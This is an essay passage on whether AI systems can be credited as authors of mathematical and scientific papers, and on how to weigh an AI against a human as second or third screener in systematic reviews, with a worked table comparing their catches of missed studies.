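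Sometimes it isn't clear which people would qualify as authors. Dahlgren's *The Leiden Declaration* describes another Erdős problem, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved after one person prompted it. Several experts then verified the solution. In February 2026, physicists tried a different approach and listed an OpenAI employee as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *What does generative AI mean for science?* Under ICMJE's rules, that person would have to meet all four criteria himself, without counting the model's contribution.

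The two sides disagree about credit much more than about responsibility. OpenAI accepts responsibility for its proofs, and Anthropic had people validate Claude's paper. OpenAI has also released 722 mathematics papers with AI-generated results. A model can't retract a paper, and according to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, OpenAI has retracted some of these because of mistakes.

Silicon Reckoner describes the Leiden position on authorship as political rather than a logical consequence of what an author is. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the rule much, since the rule exists to make sure somebody corrects the errors.

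The comparison with systematic reviews fails when it comes to checking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. He said in the announcement, covered in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

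No program can check in that way whether a trial of dance classes belongs in a review of exercise. Someone has to make that judgement and defend it when a reader objects. Review authors therefore have less freedom than mathematicians to publish work they don't yet understand.

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own models and checked the results. But a review team usually uses a model from a company that will never see the review, so the team couldn't honestly list the company as an author either.

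### Replacing a person or adding a third coder

The label matters most when a team wants the AI to replace one of its two people. Cochrane requires two people for final eligibility decisions and outcome data, so the AI can only be an additional coder for those tasks. Cochrane's rules for titles and abstracts could allow the AI to replace one person, but JBI's don't.

Where an AI could replace the second coder, it should be judged by how many of the studies missed by the first coder it finds, rather than by its overall recall, because the second coder's job is to catch those misses. For example, if a pilot contains 60 relevant studies and the first coder finds 52, the relevant measure is how many of the other 8 the AI finds.

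| Second coder | Relevant studies found alone | Found among KM's 8 misses | Missed by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RO | 51 (85%) | 6 | 2 |
| AI | 54 (90%) | 3 | 5 |

The AI has the higher recall but is the worse choice to pair with KM, because it tends to overlook the same studies. A pilot will rarely include enough of the first coder's misses to show which pairing is better, since three out of eight and six out of eight could easily differ by chance. It can still give a team reason not to replace a person just because the AI's average recall is good.

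Replacing the second screener with an AI is defensible at the title and abstract stage if the remaining person knows the criteria well and codes without seeing the AI's votes, a record is kept when either votes to include it, and the team has tested the pair on its own records. If one missed study could change the conclusions, it is safer to keep both people and add the AI.

Evidence from medicine also favours adding AI to human judgement. Bjerre cites a 2026 randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which AI as a second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%, while the doctors kept responsibility. Diagnosis is a different task from coding, however, and the trial tested AI as an aid to a doctor, so it doesn't show that AI could replace a second doctor.

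Using the AI as a third coder adds work for the human reviewers. If it keeps 300 records that both people excluded, reading all 300 in full takes two people 70 hours. Having one person reread the 300 abstracts first takes four and a half hours. That person should ideally not have screened the records before, and should know only that the records need another look.

Replacing the second coder with an AI also creates a problem at full-text screening, where one vote can no longer settle whether to include a study. If KM and the AI disagree and KM makes the final decision, the AI's vote counts only when KM changes their mind. Someone else has to resolve disagreements, so a team that replaces its second coder still needs a second person.
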